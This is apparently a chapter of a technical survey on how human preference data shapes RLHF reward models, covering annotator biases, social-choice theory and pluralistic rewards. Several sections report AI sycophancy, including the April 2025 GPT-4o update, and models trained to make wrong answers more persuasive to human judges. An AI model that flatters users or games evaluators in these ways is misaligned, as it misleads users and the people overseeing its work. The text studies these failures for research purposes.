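### Why shared mistakes are worse than random ones

Independent mistakes mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but shared ones don't. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one. The majority of five annotators will then pick the wrong answer 94% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the result less accurate. Agreement rates can't be used to detect the problem, because two annotators agree on this pair 68% of the time, exactly as often as if 80% of them had picked the correct answer.

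Policy training can then enlarge the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose annotators choose an answer that endorses a user's false belief over an equally well-written correction 55% of the time. The gap in Bradley–Terry scores is only log(55/45), or 0.20. If the starting policy endorses the belief in 30% of its answers, the best policy under each penalty strength $\beta$ endorses it this often:

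| Penalty for drifting | Answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.03 | 99.7% |

Ziegler's team used penalties of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had rescaled their scores, so the units differ, and real training usually stops short of the best policy. But a bias that barely shows in the annotators' choices can still dominate the policy's behaviour.

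Shapira and colleagues give a general formula. If a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers to a prompt have some property, such as agreeing with the user, training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's answers with the property, $m_0$ is the average over its other answers, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. The change is small if $p$ is close to 0 or 1, so a model that almost never endorses a given falsehood is fairly safe from this effect.

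The formula also shows why average scores can mislead. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 90% of agreeable answers score 0 and the most charming 10% score 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With a penalty of 2, training lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 26%. With a penalty of 0.5, training raises it from 30% to 71%, because the few charming answers become much more common. A developer who tested only the model trained with the larger penalty would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

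### Length and formatting

Long answers tend to look thorough. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers give scores from 1 to 5 to 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Scores rose with length until the texts were long enough to become repetitive.

Training can exploit this preference. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model fitted to upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The trained model wrote long responses of lower quality.

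Bansal and colleagues found no preference for length. In their human comparisons, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Responses rated 7 were only slightly longer on average than those rated 2 (48 words versus 45). However, the researchers capped responses at 128 tokens, so annotators never compared long ones. The researchers warn that their result doesn't show that people are indifferent to length in general.

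A developer can try to remove a length bias statistically by adding length to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + \gamma(\ell_i - \ell_j)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is a response's length in hundreds of words. If two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time, $\gamma$ is log(60/40), or 0.41. After fitting the model, the developer keeps the scores $r$ and drops the length term. Since 2024, Chatbot Arena's researchers have published model rankings adjusted in this way for length and for headings, lists and bold text. They found that length mattered much more than formatting.

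The adjustment can work for ranking models because each model has a single score but writes answers of many lengths. It is harder to apply to a reward model, which calculates $r$ from the text, so $r$ itself can depend on length. Adding 0.41 to $r$ for every hundred words and setting $\gamma$ to zero would leave every prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't show how much of the preference for long answers is bias and how much is a fair reward for useful detail. A developer needs other evidence for that, such as pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other.

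### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told five language models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and didn't show these instructions to the annotators. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained a factual error, leaving out refusals:

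| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but it's hard to attribute gaps this large to their bias.

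More assertive responses also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Some of this may be deserved, since better answers may also sound more confident. In a separate analysis, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusing to answer did.

The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

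The instructions already told these crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably didn't have time, so better instructions might not have helped. The study paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two answers. Instructions can also overcorrect. For example, OpenAI told annotators to reward uncertainty, and InstructGPT began hedging on simple questions.

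Asking annotators to score each quality separately helps less than one might hope, because a bad impression of one quality seems to spread to the others. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These deserved low marks for relevance, but the crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in them. They agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa, so agreement alone could have made their labels look trustworthy.

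When annotators used a checklist to look for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors somewhat more closely. A checklist is therefore an easy improvement, though it can't help with errors that annotators fail to notice.

### Agreement with the user

Early evidence for a sycophancy bias came from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each pair of responses by 23 features, such as whether a response is truthful, and uses them to predict which response the annotator chose. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness, all else equal.

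This analysis doesn't separate agreeing with users who are right from agreeing with users who are wrong. At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did separate them. They had a language model judge whether each claim a user made was valid, and grade each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. In two checks against human labels, this grader was right about 92% and 93% of the time. They applied it to three datasets of human choices:

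| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The gap also depended on the claim. These are three of the categories:

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
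|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and that preferred responses were only slightly more likely to endorse something they should have challenged. They conclude that these data weaken the simple account in which annotators like flattery and models learn to flatter.

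That seems right for Community Alignment and mostly right for Anthropic's data, but less so for Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, as the flattery explanation predicts. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points when the stakes were high, whereas in Anthropic's data it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Without ties, the overall gaps look larger, and the more agreeable response wins 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. In a dataset full of valid claims, annotators may have good reasons to prefer agreement, and this preference may do little harm if the reward model learns to recognise valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that the model instead learns only to reward agreement, and that policy training then amplifies agreement with false claims too.

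They recommend recruiting more representative annotators, sampling more varied responses, and reweighting the data so that the preference for agreement isn't concentrated on claims that need correcting. The contrast between datasets suggests that collection methods matter but doesn't show which difference in method is responsible. Chatbot Arena's voters are users judging answers to their own questions, Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of users, and Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of diverse values.

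Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty when a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. For a single prompt, it is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In the example with the 55% preference, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the annotators' bias.

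It is hard to know when to apply this correction, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Someone has to identify users' false beliefs first. The correction also only keeps sycophancy at its starting level, which may already be too high.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

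OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributed the problem more broadly to the combination of changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and likely amplified the shift. But it attributes the underlying problem to the combined changes, which it believes weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements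 of how much each cause contributed.

OpenAI's release process also failed to stop the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. Asking more users whether they like the model won't reveal sycophancy if users like being agreed with. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

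The episode is good evidence that optimising for users' approval can go wrong in a real product. It is weaker evidence about rankings by paid annotators, because a thumbs-up rates a single response and comes from the user whose opinion that response may be flattering.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A model can also win approval by making wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers about passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

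RLHF raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how many were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted its wrong answers this often:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
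| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that Wen's code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage. Because the policy couldn't learn the right answers and the reward models couldn't identify them, training could improve little except persuasiveness.

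The critics repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They didn't test the other two settings or repeat the human study. They also found that the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problems, and that its tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

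The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this much deception, but not the human judgements, which are what matter for preference data. Careful and well-motivated people accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers about passages. They used their full three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Like the reward models, they had to judge mostly by how convincing an answer sounded.

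More time would help those readers, but it may not be enough for the programmers, who spent over nine minutes on each program and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark has about 34 tests per problem, and every program that Wen and colleagues counted as wrong had failed at least one of them. Better tests would therefore probably help annotators more than another ten minutes would.

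## Can one scoring function represent many people's rankings?

Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. No scoring function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

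The Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score because each wins three of its six comparisons, exactly as equal scores predict. The model therefore predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, although preferences for each pair split two to one. The scores would also be equal if everyone found the responses equally good, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether people are indifferent or in a three-way conflict.

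If three people ranked three responses at random, majority preferences would form a cycle about 6% of the time (in 12 of the 216 possible combinations). People's rankings agree more than random ones do, so three-way cycles are probably rarer in practice, but cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows.

A single person can also have circular preferences, as with the Christmas ornaments. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of gambles in which the one with better odds had a smaller prize. Some people took the bigger prize whenever the odds were close but the better odds when they were far apart, so their choices ran in a circle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes whether individuals have such preferences as a long-standing research question. Asking each person for a full ranking removes circles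 from that person's answers, but the majority's preferences can still form a Condorcet cycle, as with the three annotators above.

### What pooled comparisons measure

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons implicitly applies a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this rule is the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

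Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

1. At the best fit, the pushes on each score balance, so each response's actual win rate equals its predicted win rate.
2. The predicted win rate of a response with score $t$ is the average of $\sigma(t - r_z)$ over all responses $z$, counting a response against itself as a tie.
3. This average rises with $t$, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score.

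The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, alternatives drawn in the same way for every response, and freedom to give each response any score, but it doesn't assume that anyone follows the Bradley–Terry model. Han and Xu's result about average ranks is closely related, because average rank and Borda count produce the same order of responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. In the following invented version, 100 students ask how to pay for college. Answer A covers savings and loans, B is a general overview, and C is a guide to the Pell Grant. The first three rows show how much each answer is worth to each group:

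| | A: savings and loans | B: overview | C: Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 well-off students | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 middle-income students | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 low-income students | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Average value | 1.90 | 2.25 | 3.05 |
| Wins against a random alternative | 55% | 62.5% | 32.5% |

If students always choose the answer worth more to them, a majority of 55 prefers A to either alternative. C, the Pell Grant guide, has the highest average value. The reward model ranks B first, because B loses narrowly to A but beats C by 80 to 20. The fitted scores are 0.21 for B, 0 for A and −0.63 for C. With a drift penalty of 0.1 and a starting policy that gives the three answers equally often, the best policy gives B 89% of the time and C about once in 5,000 answers. Hiring more representative annotators wouldn't help, because these 100 students are the users.

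Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the Borda count in effect replaces the value a person puts on a response with that value's percentile among the person's values for all the responses. C is the low-income students' favourite whether it is worth 10 to them or 2.1, so its percentile is the same in both cases. The researchers add that this can also be good, because a policy that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

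They also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average values if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary noise might roughly meet this condition. The Pell Grant answer doesn't meet it, because people differ about that answer far more than about the others. No method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these, however many people make them.

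Some choices that look purely technical also change the winner:

- If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A wins. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.
- If the starting model also produces four paraphrases of A, A's average win rate becomes 51.7% and B's falls to 50.8%, so A overtakes B. The all-pairs loss coped with near-duplicates earlier because those pairwise results fitted one set of scores exactly.
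- If 30 of the well-off students falsely rank C above B, their favourite, A, wins. If all 55 do it, C wins, which is the answer they like least.

Halpern and colleagues describe a way to correct for paraphrases by giving responses less weight in the loss when many others are similar to them. The developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

### What voting theory rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) brings his theorem to AI developers. The conditions are:

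- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. Pooled Bradley–Terry fitting violates the fourth condition, because adding paraphrases of A reversed the order of A and B although nobody's opinion of either had changed. Luce's choice axiom is a similar condition on one person's odds of choosing one response over another. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that start from rankings, so it would not apply to a rule that starts from scores that are truly comparable between people.

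When each response's score can be set independently, Bradley–Terry fitting at least respects unanimous preferences. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can violate them when the reward model calculates scores as a weighted sum of fixed features.

To see the core of their proof, suppose the features are detail and warmth. Response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 of each, and C has none of either. All annotators like warmth, but they disagree about detail. For 60% of them, a response is worth its detail plus its warmth, so they rank A, B, C. The other 40% dislike detail, and for them a response is worth half its warmth minus its detail, so they rank C, B, A.

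All three pairs split 60 to 40, so the best fit puts A as far above B as B is above C. The steps from C to B and from B to A each add one unit of detail, but only the step from C to B adds warmth. The gaps can be equal only if the reward model gives warmth, the one quality everybody likes, a weight of zero. If we make each response slightly warmer and remove a much smaller amount of detail, every annotator prefers the new versions, but the reward model scores them lower.

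Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model trained with any of a wide family of convex losses can reverse a unanimous preference, even when the training data include every annotator's opinion on every pair. It can also fail to return the majority ranking when one exists and the model could represent it. Their replacement, Leximax Copeland, fills the ranking from the top. Of the responses the linear model can put in each place, it chooses the one that beats the most others by majority vote, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm, which makes these two kinds of error less often than linear Bradley–Terry does and can handle incomplete preferences and cycles.

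Most reward models learn their features as well as their weights. This makes them more flexible, but Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that unanimity can fail for richer models too. Real annotators are also rarely in complete agreement. These theorems show that the failure is possible but give little indication of how often it happens.

### How far can average welfare fall?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio called distortion. It is the average value users would get from the best possible policy divided by the average value they get from the trained one, in the population where the method does worst. They assume that every response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that a person prefers response $i$ to $j$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_i - u_j))$. Here $u_i$ is the value of response $i$ to that person, and $\kappa$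 measures how reliably people choose what they value more. When $\kappa$ is 5, a person has a 99.3% chance of picking a response worth 1 over a response worth 0.

If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with unlimited people. At $\kappa = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in some population the policy gives users only about 40% of the value they could have had.

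Very different populations can produce the same choices. Suppose everyone in one population finds C worse than B by 0.032. In another, 10% of people find C better by 1 and the rest find it worse by 0.08. With $\kappa = 5$, C wins 46% of comparisons with B in both populations. But choosing C over B lowers average value by 0.032 in the first population and raises it by 0.028 in the second.

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. When $\kappa$ is large, people almost always choose what they prefer, so their choices no longer indicate how strongly they prefer it.

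| Method | Worst case, policy free to drift | Worst case, limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning (explained below) | About $\kappa/2$ | About $\kappa/2$ |
| RLHF | At least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | Exponential in $\kappa$ or worse |

The figures are for large $\kappa$. With limited drift, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show that real populations come close to them.

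More comparisons per person would help. With only one comparison each, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to identify what types of people the population contains. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses can serve much the same purpose. A developer who discards annotators' identifiers can no longer tell which comparisons came from the same person.

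### A spread of scores instead of one

A reward model can output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version of distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A response that divides people gets a wide spread, which pulls its win rates towards 50%. Another version gives each response a probability for every score on an evenly spaced list.

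To test the idea, the researchers mixed Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without telling the reward model which was which. They then took prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, known as jailbreaks, and checked how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

| Reward model and training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
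|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over a list, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the distribution alone made results slightly worse. The improvement came from ranking each response by a score near the bottom of its range, which lowers the rank of answers that one group of annotators would hate. This would also lower the rank of a frank answer to a divisive political question, so the method suits safety better than matters of taste. The test covered only reward models, not policies trained on them.

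### Scores for each person or group

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, a policy that ignores who is asking can disappoint the 49% every time, or disappoint everyone about half the time (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*). If the chatbot in the college example had each student's preferences, it could give everyone their favourite answer. The average value would then be 4.40, compared with 3.05 for the best single answer.

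Barreto and colleagues give person $h$ the scoring function

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

Everyone shares the same features $\phi$, but each person has their own weights $w_h$. Developers learn both from comparisons labelled with anonymous annotator identifiers. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights, which requires a few comparisons from that user.

The researchers also prove that more comparisons from the same annotators can't remove the error from sampling too few people. For a fixed number of comparisons, their error bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. But one comparison reveals very little about someone's weights, so in practice a developer has to balance the number of annotators against the number of comparisons from each. In their experiments, the method helped more when there were more annotators and when they disagreed more.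 If everyone agrees, a personal model needs more data to learn the same thing as a shared one.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives several scoring functions from people's comparisons of responses, without needing to know who made each comparison. A language model represents each response as a list of numbers, and the method subtracts the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a separate scoring function, and a new user's score is a weighted mix of them, with more weight on directions that predict that user's choices.

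The researchers applied this method to 550,000 comparisons. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the best direction for humour picked the right response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model. For user-friendliness, the best direction scored 80% and the ordinary model 51%. These results make the method look better than it is, because the researchers picked the best of 100 directions after seeing the test results. On a test of 80 items, the best of 100 coin-flippers would get about 64%. The gains are too large for luck to explain entirely, but overall accuracy is a fairer comparison, and there the best single direction scored 73.5% against the ordinary model's 71.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best single direction did slightly worse than the ordinary reward model.

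Personal scores also have social drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues warn that these scores may narrow what users read and reinforce what they already believe. A model that learns from one user's approval also has more opportunity to flatter that user.

Serving groups is a middle course between using one scoring function for everyone and using one for each person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, handle groups that overlap, such as nurses and Spanish speakers. A Spanish-speaking nurse belongs to both groups but can get only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies. Their algorithm instead keeps a mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes for the groups a person belongs to, and updates them after that person makes a single comparison. With enough data, every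 group gets the best possible worst-case distortion at the same time.

The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group has 1% of users, ten times as many comparisons are needed in total as if it has 10%. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so it got about 93% of the attainable value instead of 78%. Choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing text, and the developer has to define the groups beforehand and know which ones each user belongs to.

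### Preference functions without scores

Munos and colleagues drop the scores altogether. They train a network that reads the prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a random person prefers the first. This preference function can represent a cycle. It also doesn't depend on which other responses were in the training data, as a Borda-like score does. They then look for the policy

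$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

which no other policy beats more than half the time. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the preferred answer wins. During training, an opponent answers each prompt as well, and the policy's reward is the probability that people prefer its answer. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy.

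For the three annotators in a cycle, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Munos and colleagues argue that this reflects the population better than a single winner and is less sensitive to small changes. Suppose 34 people rank A, B, C, while 33 rank B, C, A and 33 rank C, A, B. A reward model scores A slightly higher than B and C, so training with no drift penalty produces a policy that always answers A. The equilibrium gives A 34%, B 32% and C 34%. However, developers do use a drift penalty, and with a penalty of 0.1 the reward model's best policy gives A 38%, B 33% and C 29%, so most of the difference between the two policies disappears.

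In the college example, A beats both alternatives, so Nash learning always gives A, the answer with the lowest average value. Its good worst-case guarantee doesn't prevent this because the students never choose at random. That corresponds to an infinite $\kappa$, for which the guarantee sets no limit on how bad the result can be.

Nash learning also takes a lot of computation. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Training can be unstable too. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in simple self-play, where a policy competes against itself, and proposes a steadier version and tests it on language models.

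Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, replace the game with a chain of revisions. Let $U(x,y)$ measure how strongly people prefer response $y$ to response $x$, for instance as log-odds. Starting from response $x$, the next response is $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}.$$

Each step therefore favours responses that people prefer to the current one. Repeating the step leads to a stable mix of responses from any starting point. If $U$ is a difference between two scores, the score of $x$ cancels and a single step gives exactly the RLHF policy.

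Koriyama and Liang prove that if preferences almost fit a set of scores, the first round is close to RLHF and the second adds most of what the scores leave out. They suggest that two rounds may be enough when training is expensive. Nash learning gives nearly the same result in this case. In the college example, with log-odds for $U$ and equal starting probabilities, the chain settles at 39% A, 41% B and 19% C. RLHF with a penalty of 1 gives 36%, 45% and 19%. A developer would gain much from the more complex methods only if preferences were strongly circular.

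### The case for a single score

A single score is easy to compute, check and train against. The Borda count also has some merit as a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours responses most people find acceptable over those with passionate supporters and opponents, though critics say this rewards blandness.

Much disagreement is also noise, and a personalised model may fit the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. They add that better instructions are the remedy when annotators disagree because they understand "helpful" differently.

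A product also needs a default for users whose preferences are unknown. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that RLHF improves welfare when the deployment goal is fixed and matches the reward. But if users want different trade-offs, training for one trade-off leaves fewer kinds of answer to choose from.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, question whether a prompt has one best answer. They recruited 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about contested local matters. Malaysia's independence, for example, can properly be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged whether each response was acceptable. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would discard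 at least one response that most judges accepted.

The 79% is weaker evidence of cultural pluralism than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. A reward model can also give several good responses similar scores, so it doesn't have to discard the runners-up. The study does show that forcing people to pick a winner can hide that they would accept several answers. A policy trained with a weak drift penalty may then give only one of those answers.

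### Whose preferences end up in the model?

Training on pooled comparisons gives more weight to people who supply more of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a policy trained on labels from unrepresentative contractors, such as InstructGPT's small pool, doesn't optimise society's preferences. It also cautions that some proposed alternatives, including Nash learning, aren't yet settled practice.

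Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much the choice of annotators matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from each:

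| Ratings used for training | Compared with | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points better |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points better |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | 3.4 points better |

What counts as "better" here depends on whose judgment is used, because the groups disagree about what is toxic or emotionally aware, but the models did turn out different. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a kappa-like scale, so a separate score for each group would still average over many conflicting opinions.

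How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Keeping minority opinions may explain this, but so may having more training data, since a majority vote reduces about three ratings per response to one.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) looks for similar effects in existing reward models. The researchers had the models score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with how different demographic groups had answered. Some reward models matched people's opinions better overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best to worst represented, was much the same for every model.

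## Which comparisons are worth collecting, and when can an AI model make them instead?

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between two of the moon-landing answers, the clear one (A) and the technical one (B), but only one comparison between B and the story with the rabbit (C). A beats B 731 times, which puts A's score 1 point above B's. C's true score is 1 point below B's, so C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If C wins, its best-fitting score is the highest the developer allows, and C becomes the top-scoring answer. More comparisons between A and B wouldn't correct this.

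### Scores are reliable only near the data

A scoring function is reliable only for responses similar to the ones people compared, which statisticians say the data "cover". Zhu and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind can't always fix poor coverage. They construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that picks the top-scoring one falls at least 0.1 points short of the best on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. In the moon example, the average shortfall is about 0.54 points, because the policy picks C 27% of the time and C is 2 points worse than A.

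Their remedy is pessimism, which means ranking responses by the low end of what their scores could plausibly be. For a single prompt, the pessimistic score of response $y$ is

$$\hat r(y) - c\,\sqrt{(\phi(y)-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi(y)-v)}.$$

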